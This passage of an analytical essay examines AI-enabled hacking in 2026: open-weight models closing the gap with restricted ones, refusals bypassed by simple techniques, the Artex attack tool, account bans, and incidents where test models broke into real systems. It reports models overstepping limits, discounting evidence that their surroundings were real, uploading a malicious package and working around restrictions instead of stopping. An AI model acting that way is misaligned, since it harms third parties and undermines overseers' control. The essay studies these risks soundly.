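For this skill, the restriction had therefore lasted about five months, less time than the earlier measurements suggested. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and open-weight models were another four to seven months behind the best closed ones, an open-weight model should have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval would imply seven months. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level within 6 to 12 months, but a single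 company can make the skill widely available by publishing its model.

The comparison is narrow, and it comes from a competitor that favours caution about open models. GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview in long attacks. The leading closed models had also improved by then, and by December OpenAI's best model could take over AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. So an access restriction can give defenders a fairly steady lead over the public even though no single ability stays restricted for long. If open-weight models remain about five months behind, defenders will get each new ability about five months before the public does. Whether that is enough depends on how fast defenders can make repairs, which were already the bottleneck in May.

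Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues also got round GLM-5.3's refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. This makes GLM-5.3 easier for careless criminals to misuse, but better refusals would not have solved the problem, because anyone with the parameters can train refusals away. Filtering the training data might have given longer-lasting protection, as it did in the small models, but Z.ai would then have had to leave out much of what makes the model good at programming and at finding flaws for defenders.

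Open models also have advantages. AISI points out that organisations can run open-weight models privately, without sending data to a developer or relying on one that might later change or withdraw the model, and that some safety research is possible only with the parameters. Alongside GLM-5.3, Z.ai released a service that scans code for flaws. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a few companies from concentrating power.

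Governments have not found a way to keep these advantages without the risk. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The exemption is sensible because no rule can recall the existing copies of GLM-5.3. A licence might still delay a later model, but a simplified one probably would not delay it much. The draft also does not cover access through websites and apps, where the developer can at least monitor use.

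### Attacks with ordinary models

The most prominent attacks of autumn 2026 did not require anything like Mythos Preview. In August, a Chinese security engineer published Artex, a free program that connects to any language model and directs a team of AI agents to break into a target. He intended it for penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its own systems. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that by November, criminals and state-backed hackers had used it against banks, government agencies, hospitals and many other organisations. In some attacks, they gained high-level access in under three hours.

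Artex can run on Claude or GPT, but the FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. These models were capable enough, cost little, and showed no noticeable resistance when a user described an attack as a penetration test. Price matters to someone who wants to attack many organisations. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker willing to use a weaker model could make about 70 attempts for the same money.

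Neither Project Glasswing nor better values in Claude could have prevented these attacks. If one model refuses, the attacker turns to another. Refusal still helps if the other model is less capable, but that model was evidently capable enough for these attacks. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News, in *What is ARTEX* (2026), that would-be hackers used to lack the necessary skill and "now you only need the intent to be successful".

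That is close to what Persson and Savulescu predicted for weapons of mass destruction, but Meyers exaggerates somewhat. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security research group, studied traces attackers had left behind and found that prior skill still made a large difference. Novices could build malicious programs, but these were of limited use and far worse than those experts built. Meyers adds that Artex exploits familiar kinds of flaws and that defenders know how to stop it. Its users have mostly wanted money or secrets. They are a much larger group than the people who want mass death, so we can infer little from their number about the apocalyptic residual.

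Withdrawing the tool did not help much. Its author removed it from GitHub in October and condemned the attacks, but Cox (2026), in *'The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere'*, spoke to several people who were still giving it away. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) describes how the maker of a similar tool discontinued it after attackers abused it, but independent copies remained available.

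Companies that host their models can do more about misuse, because they can close accounts. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Their owners had used AI at every stage of an attack, from choosing a victim to causing damage. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, as The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian group had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of its claims had already spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian group had placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but its social media comments drew little attention.

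Bans like these usually come after some of the harm, and the banned user can open another account or download a model. According to Greig, Amazon found groups using Artex to steal other people's credentials for AI services, then using the stolen access to look for more credentials. Monitoring what customers do might stop such a thief, but vetting them does not, because he at first looks to the AI company like the honest customer whose key he stole.

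It is also hard to tell how much misuse the companies prevent. Anthropic selected the 832 accounts because it had enough detail about them, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is or what share of it the company detects. If bans rise, attackers may have become more active or the company may have become better at noticing them. When someone gives up after a refusal, there is no victim to count. Talos found that refusals gave little protection in the cases it studied, and most attackers had persuaded the model without sophisticated techniques. But it was looking at traces left by people who had kept using AI, so its evidence probably leaves out those whom a refusal had discouraged.

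Open-weight models are even harder to study, since no company sees how people use them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Blanco reports that he took this as weakening the case for a ban on open models. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but the FBI's warning about Artex came about three months after that tool appeared, and an attacker who runs a model on his own computer may never reveal which model he used.

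### Harm that no user intended

Some of the year's alarming intrusions involved no malicious user. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* covers a similar break-in by agents that OpenAI was testing.

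In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

These models had been through extensive training in values, so the incidents are evidence against relying on such training alone. The models need not have been indifferent to harm, since a model that would never attack a real hospital may attack one it believes is fictional, and in these tests the models had a reason to believe that. Better values help only if the model also checks that belief more carefully. The same mistake could happen outside the laboratory, because recent models suspect tests more often and could wrongly take a real situation for one.

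Restrictions aimed at bad users would have done no better. The testers were the kind of users vetting is meant to approve, and their requests were legitimate. Access restrictions had kept Mythos 5 from the public, but the model caused trouble while trusted users were running it. Testers also have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the most capable systems will often run with the fewest protections while the people least likely to misuse them are using them.

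A restriction on the system itself would have worked. Without an internet connection, the models could not have reached anybody, even if they were just as skilled and reckless. In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This makes the evaluations somewhat less realistic, and it is not a solution for customers, who buy AI agents largely because the agents can act on the internet.

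Anthropic took that step after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), but it was assessing its own product and had been slow to notice some of the cases. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website for information about unsolved murders. The tip went into the spam folder. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Preventing the false tip would have taken better judgement in the model or a barrier between it and the website, because filling in web forms is not a dangerous ability that a developer could sensibly remove.
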